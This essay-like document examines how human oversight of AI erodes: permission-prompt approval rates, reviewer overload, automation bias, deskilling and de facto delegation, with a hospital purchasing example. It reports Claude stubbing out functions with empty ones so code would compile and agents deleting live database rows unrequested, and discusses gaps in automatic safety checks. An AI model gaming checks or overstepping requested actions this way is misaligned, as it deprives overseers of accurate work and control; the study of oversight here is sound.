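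### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct test of how well people check an agent's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what.

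Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Early in a session, about 17% did, compared with about 5% of testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the same commands through its automatic check, a classifier that blocks commands it rates as dangerous. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate was the same throughout a session.

Anthropic also says how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to work out the whole comparison:

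| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers therefore stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If a command had needed approval from both the testers and the check, the combined detection rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than the 89.0% for the check alone.

Habituation could explain the drop from 17% to 5%. But testers who saw the planted command early approved it 83% of the time, before a long session could have affected them, so most of the failure needs another explanation. Some testers may have brought a clicking habit from their ordinary work, and others may not have understood the command. The article also doesn't include how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop could be because they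 made up more of the remaining testers.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake wouldn't have harmed them. A developer whose own customer database is at risk might read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was watching, which would tend to make them more careful. Anthropic was about to make the automatic check the default, and a poor result for human approval helped justify that change.

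The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but ordinary mistakes are harder to recognise. Anthropic had earlier reported that the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The company wrote that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, finds the main result of Anthropic's article easy to believe. In a blog post with the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the automatic check would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the article's separate claim about malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

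Anthropic didn't publish the testers' false-alarm rate, which would show whether their approvals were rubber stamps. If they refused harmless commands 3% of the time, as Claude Code's users do with permission prompts in general, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was dangerous by 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89, over the whole study. After 50 prompts, the factor would be 0.95/0.97, or about 0.98, so an approval that late would provide almost no evidence about whether the command was dangerous.

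Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The check was optional then, so the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work, but manual approval clearly didn't prevent all serious accidents.

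### Commands and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that how readily people approve something depends on what they have to judge.

A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants done. Rejecting it wastes little effort, because the work hasn't started. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way, often for approval of one line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so a user can't tell what it will do from reading the command.

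*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds this mismatch across the products it compares. Users learn the most from plans and side-by-side views of file edits, and the least from a bare one-line command, which is what most approval prompts in use show. The purchasing officer may have a similar problem if her screen shows "gloves, nitrile, M, 60, supplier 14". She could probably say more about a monthly plan to move all the glove business to supplier 14.

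Users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or want a small addition, so the 39% figure doesn't measure the share of bad plans they catch. Plans may also be wrong far more often than commands, in which case users who checked both equally carefully would reject more plans.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do to the files, and some involved both. Users turned off the prompts despite the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they can't be used to determine how often prompts prevented it or whether the prompts were worth having.

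Many users respond by turning off the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Those users have at least decided to let the agent act alone, and the setting records that decision. A user who leaves the prompts on but approves them without reading may be little better protected, yet the log will show a human approval for every command.

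The log also doesn't record why the person approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An officer approving her four-hundredth order at five on a Friday may trust the AI no more than she did on Monday.

### More orders than hours

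Even an officer who never lost concentration could run out of time. Suppose a proper review takes her 15 minutes, because she has to check the stock records, look up the supplier's recent deliveries and sometimes telephone a ward. Reviewing all 400 orders would take 100 hours, but meetings and other work leave her 30 hours a week for reviewing, which is enough to review 120 orders properly.

If she opens every order, she has 4.5 minutes for each. Returned orders leave her less time, because she has to explain what was wrong. If she returns 24 orders a week and each takes an extra ten minutes, she loses four hours and has 3.9 minutes left for each review. Approving an order takes one click, so whenever she is behind, she can catch up by approving a doubtful order.

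Skimming all 400 orders could stop more bad ones than reviewing 120 properly. Suppose a proper review catches 60% of bad orders. If she picks 120 orders at random, they will contain on average 2.4 of the week's 8 bad ones, and she will stop about 1.4. Skimming the whole queue at 4.5 minutes per order stops more than that if she catches over 18% of the bad orders. She might reach 18% just by spotting absurd quantities. But she would rarely discover that a ward already has three months' supply in the basement, because finding out takes a phone call.

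Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the constraint in general terms. Let V be the number of items that arrive in a given period, L the reviewer time that each needs for a proper review, and C the reviewer time available. Substantive review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

In the purchasing office, the load V × L is 400 × 15 minutes, or 100 hours, and the capacity C is 30 hours. Naito argues that review becomes nominal once the load persistently exceeds capacity. Reviewers keep approving items and reporting their usual throughput, so the institution still seems to function from the outside. The officer's weekly report would show 400 orders processed and no backlog.

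Hiring reviewers may only delay this. If the load grows by a share g each year while capacity stays fixed at s times the initial load, the load overtakes capacity after

ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

years. With growth of 30% a year, an office that starts with twice the capacity it needs has 2.6 years. Doubling its staff gives it another 2.6 years, and so does doubling them again. Naito proves that steady hiring, which adds the same number of reviewers every year, also loses eventually to a load that grows by a constant percentage.

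More accurate AI doesn't necessarily help. In one of Naito's examples, the number of applications to a review agency triples while better screening halves the agency's error rate. The agency then grants half as many harmful approvals per application but 50% more in total.

Naito's argument is about institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit work and AI has made submissions easy to produce. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. Naito also assumes that mistakes do serious harm, that no mechanical test can establish whether an item is correct, and that a person or organisation is accountable for the errors.

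The hospital group doesn't fit this description, since its orders depend on the needs of its wards, which the AI can't increase. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff for a similar reason. With four officers instead of one, the group would have 120 hours for 100 hours of reviewing, and the problem would probably stay solved. But it would have to pay three more salaries to prevent errors that have not shown up in any report.

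The inequality doesn't show how far review deteriorates. An officer with 30% of the time she needs still catches some errors, so an overloaded review need not be a rubber stamp. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and cites one line of evidence, from American patent examiners. When a promotion cut the hours they had for each application, their review still had some value, but they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average.

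### A million lines in eleven days

Software seems to offer a way around the limit, because programs can check other programs. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude finished the job in 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

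The change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read more than one line per second without sleeping. He didn't try to. He read the guide that told Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, watched the output for problems, and compared a lot of the old and new code side by side. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies.

Those reviewers read everything. When one copy of Claude wrote a piece of code, at least two other copies looked for faults in it. They saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. One of them found code that freed the same memory twice, even though it compiled cleanly.

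The tests checked how the program behaved. Bun's developers had written its test suite in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms and he had made sure the tests were running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

Sumner's approval of the whole rewrite was therefore a review, because he would have withheld it if the tests had failed. But no person judged most of the individual lines. Their safety depended on the compiler, the AI reviewers and the tests, all of which missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one) and says his team has fixed them all.

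In one of the 19, Claude had set a limit to 64 where the original allowed 2,048 or more, and had left a comment calling the number a "stand-in" until a later phase. As a result, Bun could handle about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and real projects hit the limit. An attentive reader of the comment might have asked whether the later phase had happened. The tests apparently never used enough filenames to reach the limit.

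Although Sumner read only a sample of the output, he could correct a problem that ran through thousands of lines. At one stage, when told to make the code compile, Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. Instead of fixing them by hand, Sumner changed the AI reviewers' instructions, telling them to reject code that needed a paragraph-long comment to excuse a workaround. The problem stopped within hours.

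Few offices have anything like Bun's test suite. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call software engineering "somewhat the exception rather than the rule". In software development, a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, but legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. Naito leaves out work that a machine can verify, so the Bun port doesn't contradict the capacity argument.

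The purchasing office falls somewhere in between. A simple program could compare the item, quantity and delivery date on every order with the ward's request, and it would be as reliable on Friday as on Monday. The officer would then have more time to find out whether the ward needed the gloves. But if the group treats a match as proof that the order is good, it will lose her check on whether the order is needed, which the program doesn't do.

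### The cost of keeping a reviewer

Human review slows an organisation down, and its competitors may decide to do without it. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this competitive pressure will favour AI systems that act by themselves over those that only advise. The argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps nobody has sped up limit how fast the whole process can run.

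Suppose a clerk used to spend 20 minutes drafting an order before an officer spent 15 minutes checking it. An AI that drafts instantly cuts the total from 35 minutes to 15, so the office can process 2.3 times as many orders in the same working hours. Faster drafting can't raise that figure any further. But if the officer also cuts her review to 4.5 minutes, the office can process almost eight times as many. As the AI gets better at drafting, shortening her review becomes the more obvious way to save money.

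Gwern's examples include high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for a person to approve each trade loses to one that doesn't. In "advanced chess", people once improved on their computers' play by choosing among the suggested moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games. Gwern also sees signs that operational pressure was turning the overseers of American military drones into rubber stamps, because the air force couldn't recruit and keep enough people for the job.

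Chess and trading produce a clear result within hours or less, so everyone can see when the human step has become a handicap. A hospital group, by contrast, may take a year to discover that it depends on one glove supplier. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Even where the law or company policy requires a person's approval, competition can still shorten the review. The officer would still sign, but she would spend less than 15 minutes checking.

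Software companies already say that approval slows production. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* calls human review of every command a "bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic reports that with an automatic check instead, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions, and business customers who adopted the check submit about 25% more pull requests. The check may not have caused the whole increase, since these customers chose to adopt it and Anthropic wants others to do the same. But a manager who expects even half that increase will want a good reason to keep the approval prompts.

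Writing about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that some organisations are counting on savings they can't have. When an older, specialised system reports that two faces match, an officer can add information the system lacks, such as where the suspect was that day. But when a general-purpose AI summarises a case file, it is doing the analyst's own job, and the reviewer has to know the file already or read it to tell whether the summary left out something important. They conclude that general-purpose tools can deliver their promised productivity only as far as oversight is relaxed.

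That conclusion holds when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. If an analyst needs six hours to read a file and write the summary, and a reviewer needs five hours to read the file and check the summary, careful review leaves only one hour saved. A force that has planned on saving six hours will make up the other five by reviewing less. For a purchase order, comparing the quantity with the request takes a few seconds, and in the Bun project machines did most of the checking. Those jobs can keep the review and still save much of the time, though not all of it while a person still has to look.

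Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can reliably identify high-stakes work in advance, which an organisation would need to do to limit its checking to that work. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection. Many small uses of AI can also change what a whole police force knows and records, even if no single use seems important enough to check.

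Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep the most important decisions, because handing them over would bring growing risks for shrinking benefits. He agrees that competition will hand fast, "tactical" actions to AI, such as missile guidance and financial trading. But strategic decisions have larger stakes, are less urgent, and depend on criteria that people may not be able to state exactly. An AI that could make an excellent decision could instead suggest several excellent options, and people would lose little by taking the time to choose among them. A strategy that people chose slowly can still provide for a rapid response, as American nuclear strategy does.

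The capacity calculation supports him here. If the hospital group chooses its main glove supplier once a year, the officer can spend a whole week's 30 hours on it, and nobody gains much by deciding in an hour. Fatigue from repetition isn't a problem either, because there is only one decision. People also often reject Claude Code's plans, which suggests they are willing to disagree with an AI about the general direction of a job.

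Drexler's case is weaker when a decision-maker has little time. He suggests that such a person could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make a "quick, gut choice". That works if the options are excellent, but someone choosing that quickly won't find out whether they are.

He also assumes that someone recognises a strategic decision and puts it to a person. The hospital group could come to depend on one glove supplier, order by order, without its directors ever meeting to make that choice.

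## How trust and lost skill reduce checking

Suppose the hospital group hires three more purchasing officers, so nobody is short of time or worn out. The officers may still check a little less each month because the AI's orders have nearly always been right. The group should worry only if the officers are wrong about how reliable the AI is.

### Justified trust, excess trust and automation bias

We can express an officer's trust in the AI as her estimate of the share of its draft orders that are bad. Her trust is *justified* if that estimate rests on a good record and is roughly correct. If 2% of drafts used to be bad and careful checks now find that only 0.1% are, she has a good reason to spend less time on each. She has *excess trust* if she believes that 0.1% are bad when the true share is still 2%. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) uses "trust calibration" to mean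 the match between a person's trust and the amount of checking the output needs.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it oneself. It can affect even someone who knows the AI's record well. The officer might know that one order in fifty is bad and see in the stock records that the ward already has three months' supply of gloves, yet approve sixty more boxes because the draft lists sixty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also mentions anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, as the officer always does.

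*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave on how readily people give up their own judgment. The 1,372 participants could consult an AI assistant while solving reasoning puzzles, and the researchers controlled whether the assistant was right. Accurate advice improved people's scores, while faulty advice lowered them below the scores of people who had no assistant. Some people must therefore have given wrong answers to puzzles they would have solved alone. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer.

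Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) contrasts it with leaving a specific job to a tool, such as a spell-checker, which can be a sensible way to save effort. Trust and automation bias also overlap in practice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people who generally trusted technology more were more likely to follow the faulty advice.

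### Eleven thousand code reviews

The puzzle experiments were short, so they can't show how checking changes over months of work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews. The data cover seven months of 2025 and public projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

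A GitHub reviewer can approve a change, request changes or just comment. Most of these reviews were just comments, so approvals remained a minority throughout. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. They also divided each person's reviews into tenths, in order, and pooled the results:

| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
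|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Although 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later one. Yu and colleagues think that pull requests waited longer in a queue and that reviewers spent less time reading them. GitHub doesn't record reading time, so this is a guess.

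The typical pull request didn't get smaller, so shorter changes don't explain why reviewers approved a larger share of the agents' work. Reviewers also approved a smaller share of human-written changes in the same projects, so they hadn't become more lenient about everything. In January, they approved 37.8% of human-written changes and 30.7% of the agents' changes. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the figure for agents. Approval of human-written changes fell further in July, to 22.2%, but that figure comes from only 207 reviews.

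Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have rationally come to trust the agents after seeing good work. They may have cleared a growing backlog by approving. Or they may have become habituated, as people do with permission prompts, and stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more often but inspected the code as thoroughly as before.

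That last step is doubtful. A reviewer who correctly believes that an agent now makes fewer mistakes has less reason to search each change for as long. Good code also gives her less to comment on, and she has to explain a refusal but not an approval. So comments would fall as approvals rose under any of the three explanations. The comparison with human-written changes doesn't settle the question either, because better agents would also have widened that gap.

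A person's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which suggests that improvement in the agents isn't the whole explanation. If only the agents had changed, someone who started reviewing in July should have been as approving as someone who had been reviewing since January. But experienced reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent and how to word the instructions, so the code they received may have been better than a beginner's.

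Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality, and the developers of all four main agents updated them during 2025. Approvals could therefore have risen because the code improved, because reviewers checked it less carefully, or because they raised fewer objections over matters of taste, and only less careful checking would make the review less safe.

### A false track record

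In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (October 2026) planted errors in the work under review to know exactly how good it was, and also controlled what the reviewers believed about the error rate. Each AI reviewer was a separate session of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about human behaviour, but they clearly show how a false belief about quality affects checking.

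Each session received a one-page brief, drafted by another AI, with nine financial figures from three companies' filings. It could check all nine figures with nine lookups in the companies' statements. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client counted as 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

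In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it looked something up in every brief and no wrong figure got through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews. Nine of the 12 wrong figures then reached the client, so the detection rate fell from 100% to 25%. Using the time values in the instructions, the false belief saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors.

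A reviewer that believed the 3% figure was right to skip the check, since 3% is below the break-even rate of 4.5%. The model showed no sign of automation bias. It corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, and it missed errors only in briefs where it hadn't looked up such a line.

Warning the model barely helped. In another version, Lijo again put the rate at 3% but told the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. Wrong figures reached the client in 17.5% of the briefs.

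People can also form a high opinion of an AI on very little evidence. Islam and colleagues asked 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, to try CoSLR, a system that helps produce systematic reviews of research literature. CoSLR stops at three checkpoints, where the user must approve the search strategy, the selection of papers and the final report. The user can pass each checkpoint with one click.

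After about 15 minutes with the system, 22 of the 63 people (35%) rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5, while 19 rated it 1 or 2. The average was 3.02. People who expected the system to save them more time tended to trust it more. Yet about 70% wanted more opportunities to step in manually.

Islam and colleagues surveyed attitudes; they didn't observe whether anyone skipped a check or measure how accurate the reports were. Some respondents may also have taken "additional" checking to mean checks beyond the three that the system already required. Even if the 35% were right about the quality, they were right by luck, because nobody can establish that in a quarter of an hour.

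### Better AI and less effort

If people trust good systems too much, a better AI could in principle lead to worse decisions. A well-known 2022 experiment, reported in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, seemed to show this. He hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to judge the maths ability of the candidates in 44 job applications. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he could tell which judgments were right. Some recruiters got help from an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and they knew which they had. A third group had a near-perfect AI, and a fourth had none.

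Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application and followed its advice less often than those with the 85% AI, who spent about 19 seconds. Recruiters without any AI spent about 20 seconds. The better AI therefore reduced effort only compared with the worse one, which seems to have made people look harder than they would have alone.

The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. Recruiters made the right choice about 75% of the time with the worse AI and 74% with the better one, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). Recruiters' results were more clearly better with the worse AI on a second measure, which also counted their confidence, but that difference was only borderline significant.

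Collins (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Human-AI collaboration*. The better AI would have scored 85% alone, so the recruiters lost about 11 points by overruling it. By that standard, they trusted it too little. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear if the experiment were repeated, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

Later work supports a milder version of the original claim. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people judge whether statements were true or false, with or without an AI's estimate. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little damage. The bigger problem was that they gave the AI's estimate too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information.

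The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for those remaining cases added almost nothing. The experiment used an AI from 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a leading model from mid-2026, the best mixture of people and AI would be only negligibly better than the AI alone.

Both experiments used yes-or-no questions with known answers, and the AI had all the relevant information in much the same form as the person did. The purchasing officer has better reason to overrule her AI when she knows about a patient's latex allergy and the AI lacks that information. But she has that advantage only as long as she keeps up her knowledge of the wards.

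### Skill that fades

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system does, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, so the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most.

Before the AI, the purchasing officer probably drafted orders herself. She telephoned wards to ask what they needed and learned which of them ordered too much. Now that the AI drafts the orders, she has less reason to call. A year later she may get a draft for twice the usual number of gloves and have no idea whether that is odd. She can then judge the order no better than the temporary worker who covered for her. Being more suspicious of the AI wouldn't help much, because she would only send back more good orders.

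Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents causes this kind of decline, or, in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The agent searches, compares and plans while the person approves a stream of results, so she gets less practice at weighing evidence and gradually loses track of what is going on. She then relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan exactly or that code is correct because it passes its tests. People who learn a job with the AI already in place may never develop the skill.

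Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research. Much of that research concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and some consists of developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to think that supervising an agent is hard, but they don't show that people get worse at it. Showing that would require testing the same people before and after they had spent time supervising agents.

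Medicine has come closest to such a test. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI that helps doctors detect adenomas, but doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

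Working without AI assistance, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The procedures were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so part of the drop may be due to different patients or the time of year.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after researchers removed it. It recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of procedures before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before the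 AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unassisted work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors had perhaps got used to having the AI point things out, and hadn't really lost a skill. But a few of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small lasting decline.

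Both studies measured how well doctors do the job without AI, not how well they catch an AI's mistakes. The equivalent for the purchasing officer would be drafting orders by hand for a week while the software is down. If she could still do that well, she could probably still recognize a bad order, but she might not check the orders.

### When less checking is right

Checking less is sometimes the right choice. If the AI gets better and the officer knows it, she should check less and use the time for something else. Lijo also offers a simple mathematical model of how much checking is worthwhile.

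Suppose that a share q of drafts is bad, and that it takes κ minutes on average to find the fault in a bad one. If the officer looks for V minutes, she finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), so each extra minute helps less than the one before. A fault costs R minutes to repair if she finds it and c minutes to sort out later if she doesn't. The checking time that keeps the expected total as low as possible is

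V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

If q is below q†, checking costs more time than it saves, and she should stop. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 10 hours, which makes q† about 0.85%. This assumes quicker checks than the 15-minute reviews that left the officer short of time. With 400 orders a week, the model gives these results:

| Share of bad drafts | Best checking time per order | Detection rate | Bad orders approved per week |
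|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 3.4 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 3.4 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 2 |

When the AI halves its error rate from 2% to 1%, the reviewer's best response is to check so much less that just as many bad orders get through, so the only benefit is the time she saves. At 0.5%, she rubber-stamps every order, and her trust is justified. A manager who measured only her detection rate would see it fall from 58% to zero and might reasonably suspect habituation.

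Excess trust looks much the same to her. Suppose 2% of drafts are still bad but she believes the figure is 0.2%, so she checks nothing. She saves about 29 hours a week, while other people spend an extra 46 hours dealing with the 4.6 additional bad orders. Unless they tell her, she won't learn that she was wrong, because she no longer looks for mistakes. After a few months she may remember the orders as free of mistakes, even though she never read them.

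The right amount of checking also depends heavily on how long a missed fault takes to fix. If it took 100 hours instead of 10, the officer should spend almost 16 minutes on each order at an error rate of 2%, and 9 minutes even at 0.5%. The model assumes that she knows how long a fix takes, that she never raises a false alarm, and that the AI's error rate stays the same, though a faulty price list could change that rate overnight.

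The hospital group needs an independent estimate of the AI's error rate to find out whether an officer's trust is justified. Lijo calculates that finding no faults in 352 carefully checked drafts would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%. That is less than a week's orders, but an AI with a true error rate of 0.5%, which is good enough to leave unchecked in this example, would pass the test only about 17% of the time. The group would do better with a larger sample that allowed a few failures.

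The same kind of audit could settle much of the argument about the GitHub reviewers. Independent programmers who didn't know the dates or verdicts would look for faults in a sample of the agents' pull requests from the first and last months, including rejected ones. If the share of faulty submissions had dropped sharply and the number of faulty approvals hadn't risen, the reviewers were probably right to relax. If the submissions were no better but more of the faulty ones were approved, the reviewers had relaxed too much.

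An audit alone would not show why a reviewer approves faulty work. A reviewer who thinks 1% of submissions are faulty when the audit finds 10% trusts the AI too much. One who estimates the rate correctly, opens the evidence of a fault and approves the change anyway shows automation bias. Lost skill is harder to establish. A reviewer who misses faults even when given plenty of time and asked to be careful may have lost the ability to spot them, or may never have had it. Telling which requires her result on the same test from before she started working with the AI.

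## Who decides when approval is automatic

If an audit shows that the purchasing officer catches only one bad order in twenty, the hospital group knows that her review is weak. But it may still think she decides what the hospitals buy, because the procedure names her and nobody has changed it.

*De facto delegation* is delegation that arises from practice even though the official procedure assigns the decision to a person. Economists studied it in companies long before AI could draft a purchase order. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished *formal authority*, the official right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. For instance, shareholders formally control a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose.

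Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap between formal and real authority to differences in knowledge. A boss can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more than the boss and wants roughly the same things, the boss would probably replace his proposal with a worse one. She therefore accepts it, which gives him real authority without formal authority.

### A model of the boss who doesn't know

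Aghion and Tirole had nonroutine decisions in mind, so a single glove order is a poor example. Suppose instead that the hospital group reconsiders its suppliers for several hundred products, and the AI proposes one for each product.

In the model, a principal (the officer, acting for the group) and an agent (the AI) look for the best option. The principal learns what every option is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks the option she likes best, which brings her a benefit of 1. If only the agent is informed, it proposes the option it likes best and she accepts. With probability α, that option also suits her. Otherwise it brings her nothing. If neither is informed, the old supplier stays and the benefit is again zero. Leaving out the cost of finding things out, her expected benefit is

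E + (1−E)eα.

Aghion and Tirole call α "congruence". An AI's preferred option is the one that scores highest on whatever its developers trained it to optimise, so α measures how well the AI is aligned with the people it works for.

Let e be 0.9. At first the officer knows the market well enough to choose for herself 60% of the time. Two years later, short of time and out of touch with the wards, she can do so only 5% of the time. The model gives these results:

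| | E = 0.6 | E = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's choice | 60% | 5% |
| AI's choice | 36% | 85.5% |
| Old supplier stays | 4% | 9.5% |
| Expected benefit if α = 1 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Expected benefit if α = 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Expected benefit if α = 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The AI's share of the decisions more than doubles, although the officer has the same job title and clicks the same button. The group also becomes much more dependent on α. A fall in α from 1 to 0.3 reduces the group's benefit by about a quarter while the officer knows the market, and by two thirds once she no longer does.

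Accepting proposals blindly is sensible for an uninformed principal here only because a mismatch does her no harm. Suppose it does harm L. An unchecked proposal is then worth α − (1−α)L on average, which is negative if L is above α/(1−α), or about 2.3 when α is 0.7. If a bad supplier does three times as much harm as the best one does good, the officer should refuse every proposal she hasn't looked into. If she keeps approving them, her expected benefit at E = 0.05 is about −0.12, and the group would be better off keeping all its old suppliers.

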